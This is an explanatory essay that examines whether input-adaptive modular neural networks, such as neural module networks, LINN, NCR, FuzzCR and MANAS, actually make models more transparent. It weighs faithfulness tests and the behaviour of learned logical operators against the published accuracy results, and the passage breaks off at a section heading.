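# Do input-adaptive neural architectures make models more transparent? The claim and the evidence

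## What input-adaptive architectures are and how an explanation can be tested

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the numbers, called parameters, that these operations use. In most networks, the sequence is the same for every input. In an input-adaptive architecture, the arrangement of operations depends on the input, so two questions, pictures or users may get different networks built from the same parts. When those parts have names such as *find*, *count* or AND, a person can read the arrangement, and some of the researchers who build these systems have taken this as a gain in transparency. *Learn Basic Skills and Reuse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes MANAS, a recommender system that assembles a logical network for each user. It states that such an architecture "may improve the model transparency"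 but leaves the testing to future work.

It is easy to produce a readable arrangement but harder to establish whether it explains the model's answer, partly because people have used "explain" to mean several different things.

### Layouts, modules and traces

A fixed network passes every input x through the same layers in the same order, although the numbers passed between layers differ from input to input. *Dynamic Neural Networks* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021) calls such networks static and contrasts them with a large family of dynamic networks, which change their structure or parameters for each input as they run.

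Modular systems are one kind of input-adaptive architecture. A controller takes the input x and outputs a layout a, which specifies which modules to run and how to connect them. A module is a reusable sub-network or function with one intended operation, and it keeps the same parameters wherever it appears. Running the modules as the layout prescribes produces intermediate outputs z₁, …, zₖ, which lead to the answer. The trace is the layout together with all of these outputs, and the system's builder would offer it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer.

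Suppose a picture shows a red cube, a blue cube and a green ball, and the question is "Is there a red cube?" The controller turns the question into the layout exist(filter[red](find[cube])). The modules run from the inside out, so find should mark the two cubes, filter should keep only the red one, and exist should return yes because something is left. "Is there a green ball?" would use the same three modules with other words in the brackets. "Are there more cubes than balls?" would need a different layout, with two finds and a comparison.

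*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced real systems of this kind. Its network for "Is there a red shape above a circle?" has five modules: two locate the red shapes and the circles, one shifts the marked region upward from the circles, one intersects the results, and one checks whether anything remains. An off-the-shelf grammatical parser and a few fixed rules served as the controller. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) used a layout predictor trained jointly with the modules. Other papers call this part a policy or a router.

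A person can read an explanation directly from a model's layout only when the model chooses among named operations. Much adaptive computation doesn't involve named operations and exists to save work. Han and colleagues list six advantages of dynamic networks, with efficiency first and interpretability last, and say only that these properties "may shed light" on how networks reach decisions. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that a 28-layer language model normally runs all 28 layers for each token (a word or piece of a word), whether the token is "the" in a stock phrase or the last digit of a calculation. Early-exit methods stop once the next token looks settled, so the layout is a single number that shows only how soon the computation stopped. Layer skipping gives a list of layer numbers, which doesn't show what any layer did either. Mixture-of-experts models use a router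 to send each input to a few of many parallel sub-networks. These experts have numbers instead of names, so researchers have to find out after training whether an expert does anything they can name.

### What "transparent" can mean

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers regularly called models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent to the extent that a person can understand how it works. Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to extract useful information from a trained model, often without revealing how the model works. Familiar examples are saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, which score parts of the input by their influence on the output.

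Lipton then split transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, say, that it converges to a unique solution. Researchers still sort models this way, for example in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

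By these standards, a modular neural network can have little more than a coarse kind of decomposability. Stepping through the weights of a typical find module by hand is impractical, and its training comes with no better guarantees than the rest of deep learning. The builder can give a plain description of each module as a whole, but that is less than Lipton's definition requires, and the description still has to be accurate. Lipton also points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the same would be true of a layout of two hundred modules.

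Explainability is a looser term. *NEWRON* (2021), following a survey by Arrieta and colleagues, treats interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one, covering any action that details the model's inner workings for a human. A model is interpretable by design when its builders offer its own structure as the explanation, which is the usual claim for modular networks. Usage is inconsistent, and the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for failing even to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model.

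### Faithful, plausible, useful

An account of either kind can be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the computation behind the output, from plausibility, how convincing it looks to people. A second network trained on human-written justifications will produce fluent reasons for a prediction, but those reasons may have played no part in it. They worry most about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual grounds.

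Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc method. They cite the example of attention, the weights that a network places on parts of its input. Some researchers had read these weights as a built-in explanation, but experiments in 2019 cast doubt on that reading. The warning applies closely to modular networks, because a trace made of sensible English words seems highly plausible even before anyone has tested it.

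They also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic can always find an input on which the two differ. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. One common test is erasure, in which the experimenter deletes the parts of the input ranked as important in the explanation and checks whether the decision changes. With a modular network, the experimenter can also overwrite the output of a single step.

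None of this involves people, but *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as putting a system's workings into words or pictures that a person can follow. The paper ranks evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded tests give the explanation to people doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded tests give lay people a simplified task. Functionally-grounded tests use a formal proxy, such as sparsity, instead of people, and are useful only if earlier experiments have linked the proxy to human understanding. The number of modules in a layout is a proxy of this kind, and so is the mere presence of a layout.

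The most important human-grounded test for traces is forward prediction, in which a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, used a version in which people saw the intermediate steps but not the final answer, and judged whether the model would get the question right. Half the examples were failures, so guessing would score 50%. They asked separately how clear the steps seemed, because a person can find a trace clear and still form false beliefs about the model.

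An explanation that helps users make better decisions may still not be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answer. For similar reasons, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) separates three standards: how well the model predicts, how well the interpretation describes the model, and how relevant the interpretation is to its audience.

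### Four questions to put to a trace

For modular and other input-adaptive systems, these distinctions come down to four questions:

1. Can a person read the layout?
2. Does each module do what its name says?
3. Does the trace account for the answer, so that changing a step changes the answer as expected?
4. Does the trace help people predict the model or catch its errors?

A person can tell whether a layout is readable by inspecting it, and systems with named modules mostly pass this test because of how they are designed. In the 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues, the layouts used on photographs never had more than four modules.

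A module's name may not describe what the module does. Andreas and colleagues called their names "a notational convenience". Nothing makes the module labelled *cat* recognise cats at the outset, and if it learns to, it does so as a by-product of end-task supervision, meaning training on final answers only. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term module-wise faithfulness for how closely each module's output matches what a person would expect from its name, and measured it against human annotations. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because labels reflect what the model *ought* to do. The objection has some force. A find[cube] module that mistakes a cardboard box for a cube scores badly, even if the trace records the mistake accurately and the answer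 depends on it. But a module's name is a claim about its output, and checking that claim seems to require somebody who knows what a cube is. It makes sense to score the names separately from the link between trace and answer.

Testing that link requires an intervention. Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, show why observing that a controller's output varies with the input is not enough. They recorded the values that a controller produced for each text, switched the controller off, and reran the otherwise unchanged model with values from a different text or with fixed averages. In FeatureGate, a 76-million-parameter language model whose controller rescales each layer's contribution, using one constant per layer kept 98.7% of the performance advantage that the correct values had over a single average for the whole network. The values did vary with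 the text, but that variation contributed little to performance. In MUDDPythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose controller mixes information across layers, values from another text raised the prediction error (negative log-likelihood) by 1.91, so that model does depend on matching the values to the text. Both models run every block on every input, so they fall outside the strict definition of an input-adaptive architecture, but the same swap would work on layouts.

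An intervention can also show that the explanation is wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's mechanism should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A trace is falsifiable if it implies, before anyone runs the experiment, what the answer should become when a given step changes.

### Three models with one layout

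The red cube example shows that the four questions can have different answers. Suppose three models receive the picture of the red cube, the blue cube and the green ball, use the same layout and give the same correct answer.

| Step | Modules as named | Merged steps | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| find[cube] | red cube, blue cube | red cube | green ball |
| filter[red] | red cube | red cube | nothing |
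| exist | yes | yes | yes |

In the model with merged steps, find has learned to mark only red cubes, and filter passes on whatever it receives, so neither module does what its name says. The trace is still somewhat informative, because a person who sees filter's output can predict the answer: if the output is empty, the answer is no. But some interventions don't have the effects that the module names imply. If a picture's only cube is blue and someone adds that cube to find's output by hand, filter should remove it and the answer should stay no. Instead, the answer changes to yes. Subramanian and colleagues give a real example from a network checking a sentence about black dogs. Its find[dogs] module missed one of the dogs because it had taken over filter's job, but the final answer was still right.

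The bypass model is readable but fails the other three tests. Its exist module receives the picture as well as the filter module's output, and it has enough parameters to have learned the whole task on its own. The find and filter modules therefore got little useful signal in training, and their outputs are noise. If an experimenter overwrites the filter module's output with the red cube, the ball or nothing, the answer is still yes. A person who saw the first two steps but not the answer would predict no, or would bet that the model had failed, and either guess would be wrong.

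This design is plausible. When Subramanian and colleagues gave a counting module direct access to the visual features, they found a case where it returned the correct count, three, although the find module's outputs were meaningless for most of the candidate objects. The 2015 system of Andreas and colleagues deliberately includes a way to bypass the modules. It averages the module network's prediction with that of a recurrent network that reads only the question, which raised accuracy on a benchmark of photographs from 42.7% to 54.8%. If the question is what color the bear is, the recurrent network can answer "brown" even if no module has found a bear.

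## Learned AND, OR and NOT modules: do they compute logic?

Logical modules are a good place to check whether a module's name describes what it does. A four-row truth table defines exactly what an AND module should output, whereas it is hard to specify what a *find* module should output for every picture. *Neural Logic Reasoning* (Shi, Mao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Logic-Integrated Neural Network (LINN), which learns AND, OR and NOT as three small neural networks and connects them differently for each logical expression.

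### From an expression to a network

In LINN every logical variable is a vector of 64 numbers, random at first and adjusted in training. The AND module joins two such vectors end to end and returns a third vector of the same length:

AND(a, b) = H₂ · ReLU(H₁ · [a; b] + c)

Here H₁, H₂ and c are learned parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. OR has the same form with its own parameters, and NOT takes a single vector. The three modules together have about 33,000 parameters, regardless of the expression's length. Nothing in the formula is specific to logic, and before training, AND and OR differ only in their random starting values.

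A random vector T stands for True and never changes. False, or F, is whatever NOT(T) returns. To find out how true a vector w is, LINN takes the cosine of the angle between w and T, multiplies it by 10, and uses the sigmoid function to squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

Sim(w, T) = sigmoid(10 · cos(w, T))

A vector at a right angle to T scores 0.5, which is the cutoff between true and false.

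Take the expression (vᵢ ∧ vⱼ) ∨ ¬vₖ, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". LINN evaluates it in four steps:

1. a = AND(vᵢ, vⱼ)
2. n = NOT(vₖ)
3. e = OR(a, n)
4. p = Sim(e, T)

Suppose the cosine between e and T is 0.3, so p is about 0.95. If the training data label the expression true, the error (cross-entropy, here −ln p) is 0.05. If they label it false, the error is about 3, and training changes the three variable vectors and the modules to turn e away from T. The expression ¬vᵢ ∧ (vⱼ ∨ vₖ) would use the same vectors and modules, arranged differently. In LINN the expression fixes the layout, so no controller chooses it, whereas MANAS searches for a layout.

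Correct final answers don't require AND to behave like conjunction, so Shi and colleagues added ten penalties, called logical regularizers, one for each of ten laws. Three of them are:

| Law | Penalty for a vector w |
|---|---|
| Double negation: ¬¬w = w | 1 − Sim(NOT(NOT(w)), w) |
| Annihilator: w ∧ F = F | 1 − Sim(AND(w, F), F) |
| Complementation: w ∨ ¬w = T | 1 − Sim(OR(w, NOT(w)), T) |

The penalties apply to all the variable vectors and intermediate results that come up in training, and to no others. The full loss is

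L = L_task + λ₁ Σ rᵢ + λ₂ Σ ‖w‖² + λ₃ ‖Θ‖²

where the rᵢ are the ten penalties, Θ stands for all the parameters, and each λ sets the weight of its term. The last two terms keep the vectors and parameters from growing too large.

If every vector were exactly T or F, two of the laws would fix AND's truth table, since w ∧ T = w gives two rows and w ∧ F = F gives the other two. But LINN's vectors only have to be less than 90 degrees from T to count as true, or more than 90 degrees to count as false. A vector 78 degrees from T still scores 0.89, so two vectors can both count as true and have little else in common. The next module receives the whole vector and can use any of it. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information passes through a step in a form the step's label doesn't describe.

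### Solving equations

Shi and colleagues first tested LINN on a problem where logic alone determines the right answers. They assigned random truth values to 1,000 variables, hid those values from the model, and generated 3,000 expressions from the variables. Each expression had one to five clauses joined by OR, and each clause had one to five variables or negated variables joined by AND. They trained LINN on 80% of the expressions with their truth values, then had it predict the values of expressions it had not seen.

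With the regularizers, LINN got 94.4% of the expressions right. Without them it got 83.5%, and the best of the networks that read an expression as a plain sequence of symbols got 64.9%. The sequence networks are a weak baseline, because a rule that ignores the variables and uses only the number and length of the clauses would score about 70% if all clause counts and lengths are equally common. Conventional logic solvers also do well on clean problems of this kind, as the paper acknowledges. Comparing the two versions of LINN is more informative, because they have the same layouts and differ only in the regularizers, which raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

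LINN's variable vectors also largely separated true variables from false ones, although its training data never included the value of any single variable. When Shi and colleagues plotted the vectors in two dimensions, they fell into two clusters. Labelling one cluster true and the other false matched the hidden values for 95.9% of the variables.

Regularizers seem to matter less when data are plentiful. In an earlier version of the system, which Shi, Chen and colleagues described in *Neural Logic Networks* (2019), there were five expressions per variable instead of three. Accuracy was 97.2% with the penalties and 90.6% without them, a gap of under 7 points. (That paper also gives 95.9% for the recovered truth values, so it is unclear which experiment the figure belongs to.)

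All this is decent but indirect evidence that the trained modules act roughly like logical operations on this task. A direct test would be to feed T and F to the three modules and check the ten rows of their truth tables, or to measure the ten penalties at the end of training, but the 2020 paper reports neither.

### Recommending films and electronics

Shi and colleagues then used LINN as a recommender system, with each film or product as a variable and each customer's history turned into a logical expression. For a customer who liked v₁ and disliked v₂, the expression for a candidate v₃ was (v₁ ∧ v₃) ∨ (¬v₂ ∧ v₃). The model recommended the candidates whose expressions came out closest to T. In the test, it ranked one item the customer had liked among 100 others. The measure, nDCG@10, is 1 if the liked item comes first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten.

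On ML-100k, a set of 100,000 film ratings, LINN averaged 0.4064 with the logical regularizers and 0.4022 without them. On a larger set of Amazon electronics reviews, the scores were 0.4191 and 0.4152. The strongest competing model, a sequence network called NARM, scored 0.4022 and 0.4051, so LINN without the regularizers matched it on films and beat it on electronics. On ML-100k, leaving the disliked items out of the expressions lowered the score to 0.3990, a larger drop than from removing the regularizers.

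Differences this small should be interpreted cautiously in any case. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders whose results they could reproduce.

The tuned weights are consistent with the scores. Shi and colleagues set the weight of the regularizers to 0.01 and 0.1 on their two equation datasets, and to 0.000001 and 0.00001 for recommendation. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the tasks have different losses, but larger weights made the recommendations worse. Shi and colleagues explain that recommendation isn't a pure logic problem and that strict rules limit what the model can express.

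A simpler reason the laws matter so little here is that the customers' expressions can't all be true at once. The paper's own example has iPhone ∧ iPhone case = T and iPhone ∧ Android data cable = F. The first equation requires iPhone to be true, so the second requires the Android cable to be false. But another customer owns an Android phone and buys the cable, which gives Android phone ∧ Android data cable = T and requires the cable to be true. Each product has one vector for all customers, so no assignment of truth values satisfies all three equations. A module that gets all three right isn't computing conjunction. It has probably learned which products go together, and Shi and colleagues themselves interpret its output for a pair of films as the probability that someone who likes one will like the other.

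That is a sensible thing for a recommender to learn, and it would support an explanation such as "we suggest this case because you bought an iPhone." The paper proposes explanations of this sort, picking out the clause closest to T, and calls them a step towards explainable recommendation. They might be faithful, which one could test by replacing the highlighted clause with F and checking whether the product drops in the ranking. But good recommendations don't show that the modules are reasoning logically, because removing the laws hardly changed recommendation accuracy. It lowered accuracy much more on equations, where logic determines the answers.

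### The laws that nobody enforces

LINN's ten penalties leave out several familiar laws, such as the rule that the order of inputs doesn't matter (a ∧ b = b ∧ a). Shi and colleagues encouraged this by shuffling the inputs when they calculated the penalties. The 2019 version also shuffled the grouping to encourage associativity, so that (a ∧ b) ∧ c and a ∧ (b ∧ c) would give the same result. Shuffling during training encourages the modules to follow these laws but doesn't guarantee that they will on new inputs.

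LINN has no penalty for violating distributivity, a ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c), or De Morgan's laws, such as ¬(a ∧ b) = ¬a ∨ ¬b. Instead, it keeps every expression in disjunctive normal form, meaning an OR of ANDs. Any propositional expression has an equivalent in that form, so the network never has to handle both sides of these equations. This works for prediction, but it limits what a person may conclude from a trace. Anyone who rephrases "not both a and b" as "either not a or not b" is describing a network that LINN never ran, and that network might give a different answer.

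The newer *DMWM* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2025) still omits distributivity and De Morgan's laws. It puts LINN's modules into a world model, a network that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change, and adds regularizers for implication. It defines w → m as ¬w ∨ m, so the four new penalties it lists are LINN's existing laws for OR with NOT(w) as one of the inputs.

### Rules for each user

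Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Collaborative Reasoning*, took the step from LINN's shared product vectors to rules about individual users. In their system, NCR, a small network first combines a user and an item into an event vector e, which stands for "this user likes this item". The user's history then becomes a rule:

e₁ ∧ e₂ ∧ … ∧ eᵣ → eₓ

The rule is that a user who liked all these items will like x. The team rewrote it as ¬e₁ ∨ ¬e₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬eᵣ ∨ eₓ, so that the network needs only NOT and OR. Items the user disliked pass through an extra NOT, so the network's layout depends on the user's history. Because each event belongs to a particular user, the iPhone owner and the Android owner no longer contradict each other.

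The rewriting depends on De Morgan's law, which holds for the symbols but which no penalty imposes on the modules. Chen and colleagues trained a second model on the equivalent form that uses AND, ¬(e₁ ∧ … ∧ eᵣ) ∨ eₓ, and a third with the implication backwards, so that liking x implies having liked the earlier items. The nDCG@10 scores, including those of the original model without regularizers, were:

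| Model | ML-100k | Movies & TV | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT and OR only | 0.4240 | 0.4670 | 0.3878 |
| Equivalent form with AND | 0.4224 | 0.4521 | 0.3626 |
| Implication reversed | 0.4144 | 0.4506 | 0.3541 |
| NOT and OR only, no regularizers | 0.4219 | 0.4535 | 0.3649 |

On the two Amazon datasets (movies and electronics), switching to a logically equivalent rule lowered the score more than the next step, reversing that rule. Chen and colleagues attribute the first drop to sparse data, because the AND form has a third module to train, and they may be right. The models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show how badly any one of them violates De Morgan's law. Measuring that would require running both forms through the same trained modules. Still, the "reasonable logical structure" that the researchers credit with part of the method's success seems to have helped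 less than having fewer modules.

The regularizers helped more here than in LINN's recommendation experiments, at least on the sparse Amazon data. But a penalty can also help by keeping a flexible network from fitting noise, so this improvement doesn't show that the modules compute logic.

The rule itself also poses a difficulty, because the user's history would have no effect on the result if every event vector were exactly T or F. The user liked items e₁ to eᵣ, so these are all true, their negations are all false, and the whole expression has the same value as eₓ. Disliked items are negated twice and also come out false. If the history does improve the ranking when it passes through the rule, the vectors must carry more than truth values.

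An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this reading. They added a penalty that pushed each event vector towards T if the user had liked the item and towards F if not. As they increased the penalty's weight, the ranking score on ML-100k fell sharply. They concluded that a recommender has to combine logic with flexible learned vectors. Labelling each step of the trace "true" or "false" would therefore leave out information that the model uses.

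### Exact operators instead of learned ones

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzy Collaborative Reasoning*, object that the modules of LINN and NCR don't fully satisfy basic logical laws such as associativity and need a lot of training data for each operation. *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) makes the same complaint about learned logical operators in general and adds that errors may build up when a model chains the operators.

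Their own system, FuzzCR, has no logical modules to train. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and computes the operations with fixed formulas from what is known as product logic:

- x ∧ y = xy
- x ∨ y = x + y − xy
- ¬x = 1 − x

The only learned parts of the model are the vectors for users, items and relations. Each vector has 64 numbers between 0 and 1, and the formulas apply to each position separately.

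FuzzCR scored 0.4719 on ML-100k, against 0.4240 for NCR and 0.4151 for LINN. On Amazon sports products, the three scored 0.3044, 0.2562 and 0.2724, respectively. Exact logic may not explain FuzzCR's lead, because another system in the comparison, CBox4CR, came close on both datasets (0.4624 and 0.2989), even though Yuan and colleagues point out that it can't properly represent OR or NOT.

A transfer test provides a better argument for fixed operators. Yuan and colleagues trained the vectors only on single links between a user and an item, then used them in the full recommendation expression with no further training. They performed slightly better than LINN on films and more clearly so on sports products, but worse on beauty products (0.2801 against 0.3057). A fixed formula can be applied in any layout, including one that learned modules would not have been trained on.

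The paper also states that its operators satisfy the fundamental laws of logic. It relies on a list of eight laws from *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (Chen, Hu and Sun, 2021), which describes the list as not exhaustive. The list includes commutativity, associativity and double negation, but not x ∧ x = x, distributivity, or the law of excluded middle, x ∨ ¬x = 1. Non-contradiction, x ∧ ¬x = 0, appears only in a weaker form that requires the score of ¬x to fall as the score of x rises.

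Product logic breaks all four of these laws in their classical form, as setting every variable to 0.5 shows. Yuan and colleagues also tried two other standard fuzzy systems: Gödel logic, which uses the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, and Łukasiewicz logic, which uses max(x + y − 1, 0) for AND and min(x + y, 1) for OR.

| Classical law, all variables at 0.5 | Product | Gödel | Łukasiewicz |
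|---|---|---|---|
| x ∧ x should equal 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x ∧ ¬x should equal 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x ∨ ¬x should equal 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x ∧ (y ∨ z) should equal (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ z) | 0.375 and 0.4375 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0 |

De Morgan's laws do hold in product logic. *logLTN* (2023) tabulates the properties of several fuzzy systems and confirms which laws hold and which fail. All three systems agree with classical logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1, but nothing in FuzzCR's training pushes its values to 0 or 1.

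No choice of formulas would fix this completely. *Boolean and ortho fuzzy subset logics* (2014) proves, under fairly mild conditions, that fuzzy operators with x ∧ x = x must give up excluded middle or non-contradiction, and that operators without this property can't be distributive. Giving up x ∧ x = x isn't always a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* explains that using a partly true premise twice might reasonably give a different degree of truth from using it once.

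Of the three systems, product logic gave FuzzCR its best recommendations, although each of the other two satisfies classical laws that product logic does not. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to product logic's use of multiplication, which is the right way to combine independent probabilities. So here too, satisfying more classical laws did not make the recommendations more accurate.

FuzzCR does gain some transparency, because its AND computes the paper's formula exactly on every input, so nobody has to test whether the operator matches its definition. But the values it combines are hard to interpret. Each of the 64 positions represents membership in an unnamed subset, and before the AND step the model adds a learned vector for the item's place in the sequence and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. A person can therefore verify every multiplication without knowing what the numbers represent.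 Models that apply exact logic to named concepts avoid this problem, but the concepts they learn may not match the names.

*A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) presents LIA, a model whose rules refer directly to products instead of learned concepts. For each rule, LIA learns which items to include, which of them to negate, and whether to join them by AND or OR. After training, the inputs and rules take only the values 0 and 1, so the printed rule is the rule the model runs. One of the rules behind a recommendation of *The Green Mile* requires that the user has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. LIA isn't an input-adaptive architecture, because all users share the same fixed set of rules. It also isn't purely logical, because its final score is a weighted sum in which one rule can offset another. In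 the paper's illustration, one rule adds 0.82 to an item's score and another subtracts 0.55. Anyone can check a single rule in a few seconds, but LIA did best with 2,000 rules on a dataset of a million film ratings.

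## MANAS: a logical network assembled for each shopper

NCR joins every user's past items into one long conjunction. MANAS (Modularized Adaptive Neural Architecture Search), by Chen and colleagues, keeps NCR's AND, OR and NOT modules and its implication arrow, but adds a second network that determines how to combine the items to the left of the arrow. One shopper's premise might be (e₁ ∧ e₂) ∨ e₃ and another's ¬e₁ ∧ (e₂ ∨ e₃), where eᵢ means "the shopper has interacted with item i". MANAS has a vector for each item but none for the shopper, so it actually assembles a network for each sequence of recent items (four items in the main experiments).

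### How the controller builds a rule

The controller is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a vector h, its hidden state, from one choice to the next. It repeats three choices until it has used every item:

1. It chooses AND or OR, using h alone.
2. It chooses two inputs for that module from the items and intermediate results it hasn't used yet.
3. It decides, for each of the two inputs, whether to pass it through NOT first.

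Each module's output goes back into the pool of possible inputs. Since the controller can't use any input twice, combining n items always takes n − 1 AND or OR modules, and every layout is a valid logical expression.

For the second choice, the controller gives each candidate input a score:

lᵢ = w · (eᵢ + h) + b

Here w and b are learned parameters. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the controller samples from them. The third choice uses the same score. A softmax over −lᵢ and lᵢ gives a NOT the probability 1 / (1 + e^(2lᵢ)).

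Suppose three items score 1, 0 and −1. The controller picks them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and if it picks them, it negates them with probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. So at any given step, the less likely an item is to be picked, the more likely it is to get a NOT. The controller does not separately estimate whether the shopper disliked an item, so ¬e₁ in the layout should not be read as "this shopper disliked item 1".

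The formula also limits what the hidden state can do, which Chen and colleagues don't mention. The hidden state adds the same amount, w · h, to every candidate's score, and the softmax cancels anything that all the scores share. If the code matches the formula, what the controller has built so far can't change the relative chances of two items being picked, only whether they get a NOT. If h raised all three scores by 1, the picking probabilities would stay the same, while the chances of negation would fall to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50.

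### From the rule to a ranking

The paper's running example has three past items. The controller first chooses AND, with e₁ and e₃ as inputs, and negates e₁. It then chooses OR, with the AND module's output and e₂ as inputs, and negates neither. That uses up the items, so the premise is (¬e₁ ∧ e₃) ∨ e₂. To score a candidate item k, MANAS evaluates the rule (¬e₁ ∧ e₃) ∨ e₂ → eₖ, rewriting "premise → eₖ" as "¬premise ∨ eₖ":

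1. n = NOT(e₁)
2. a = AND(n, e₃)
3. p = OR(a, e₂)
4. q = NOT(p)
5. s = OR(q, eₖ)
6. score = cos(s, T)

As in NCR, T is the fixed vector for True, and the candidates with the highest scores come first.

Only the last two steps involve the candidate. Before that, MANAS uses the layout to compress the shopper's history into q, a vector of 64 numbers. It then compares q with every candidate in the same way, so the layout affects the ranking only through q. Ordinary sequential recommenders also compress a history into a vector.

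It is easy to count the possible layouts. When i inputs remain, the controller can choose among i(i − 1)/2 pairs, two modules and four patterns of negation. Multiplying these together for every i from 2 to n gives

4^(n−1) · n! · (n − 1)!

which is 192 for three items and 9,216 for four. For ten items, the longest history that Chen and colleagues tried, it is about 3.5 × 10¹⁷.

Many of these layouts are logically equivalent. The 9,216 layouts for four items express only 832 different truth functions. That figure isn't in the paper but comes from counting the expressions that use each variable once. The example's premise is equivalent to ¬(e₁ ∨ ¬e₃) ∨ e₂. The controller can build either version, but they are different networks and may rank the candidates differently.

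### Training two networks in turn

Chen and colleagues alternate between training the controller and training the logical network. They first freeze the controller and make one pass through the training data. For each history, the controller samples a layout, and they adjust the modules and item vectors so that the item the shopper chose next scores higher than a random item the shopper never interacted with. All layouts share these parameters, so there is no need to train a new network for each one.

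Chen and colleagues then freeze the logical network and train the controller on the validation set, where the target is each shopper's second most recent item. The reward is the sum of two ranking measures, nDCG and the hit ratio (the share of shoppers whose target item ranks among the top items on the list). Sampling a layout involves a series of discrete choices, so gradients can't pass through it. Instead, they use REINFORCE, a method that makes choices more likely if the resulting reward is above the recent average and less likely if it is below. The controller makes 50 passes through the validation set for every pass the logical network makes through the training data. Performance levelled off after about 30 rounds of 1.2 hours each.

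The reward measures only ranking accuracy. If the controller produces rules that a shopper would find sensible, it is because those rules also rank well.

### Accuracy, with and without adaptation

The experiments used Amazon data on beauty products, mobile phones and groceries. The models ranked each shopper's most recent item among 99 random others. As a control, Chen and colleagues built NANAS, a non-adaptive version of the model. Its controller receives positions ("first item", "second item") instead of the items, so it learns one layout for all shoppers.

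| Model | Beauty nDCG@10 | Beauty hits@10 | Phones nDCG@10 | Phones hits@10 | Grocery nDCG@10 | Grocery hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCR | 0.2163 | 0.3420 | 0.2140 | 0.3602 | 0.2490 | 0.4010 |
| NANAS | 0.2820 | 0.4316 | 0.2915 | 0.4682 | 0.2731 | 0.4402 |
| MANAS | 0.2933 | 0.4507 | 0.3149 | 0.4971 | 0.2882 | 0.4444 |

MANAS beat NANAS on every measure, which is decent evidence that adapting the layout improves recommendations. The advantage was clearest for phones. For groceries, the difference in hit ratio was small (0.4444 versus 0.4402), and Chen and colleagues don't mark it as statistically significant.

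However, most of the improvement over NCR came without adaptation. NANAS achieved 85% of MANAS's gain in nDCG@10 on beauty products, 77% on phones and 61% on groceries. That gain may not all come from a better layout, because NCR and NANAS differ in other ways. For example, NCR has vectors for users, and the NANAS controller learns from the validation set.

### What the paper claims about transparency

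In the paper's conclusion, Chen and colleagues write that the architecture "may improve the model transparency", "provide model explainability" and help systems learn to define problems. They call these directions promising to explore.

That is a modest claim, and none of the paper's five research questions tests it. They cover whether MANAS beats human-designed recommenders, whether adaptation helps, whether the controller needs to explore, how efficient the system is, and how history length affects accuracy and training time. The paper shows the layouts for two sequences of beauty products, but it identifies the products only by numbers such as 384 and 791. A reader can see that the layouts differ but can't judge whether either makes sense as a rule about shopping.

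The arguments below use the paper's formulas and results to examine the claim further. Chen and colleagues don't make these arguments, but most of the numbers come from their experiments.

### Which of twenty layouts is the explanation?

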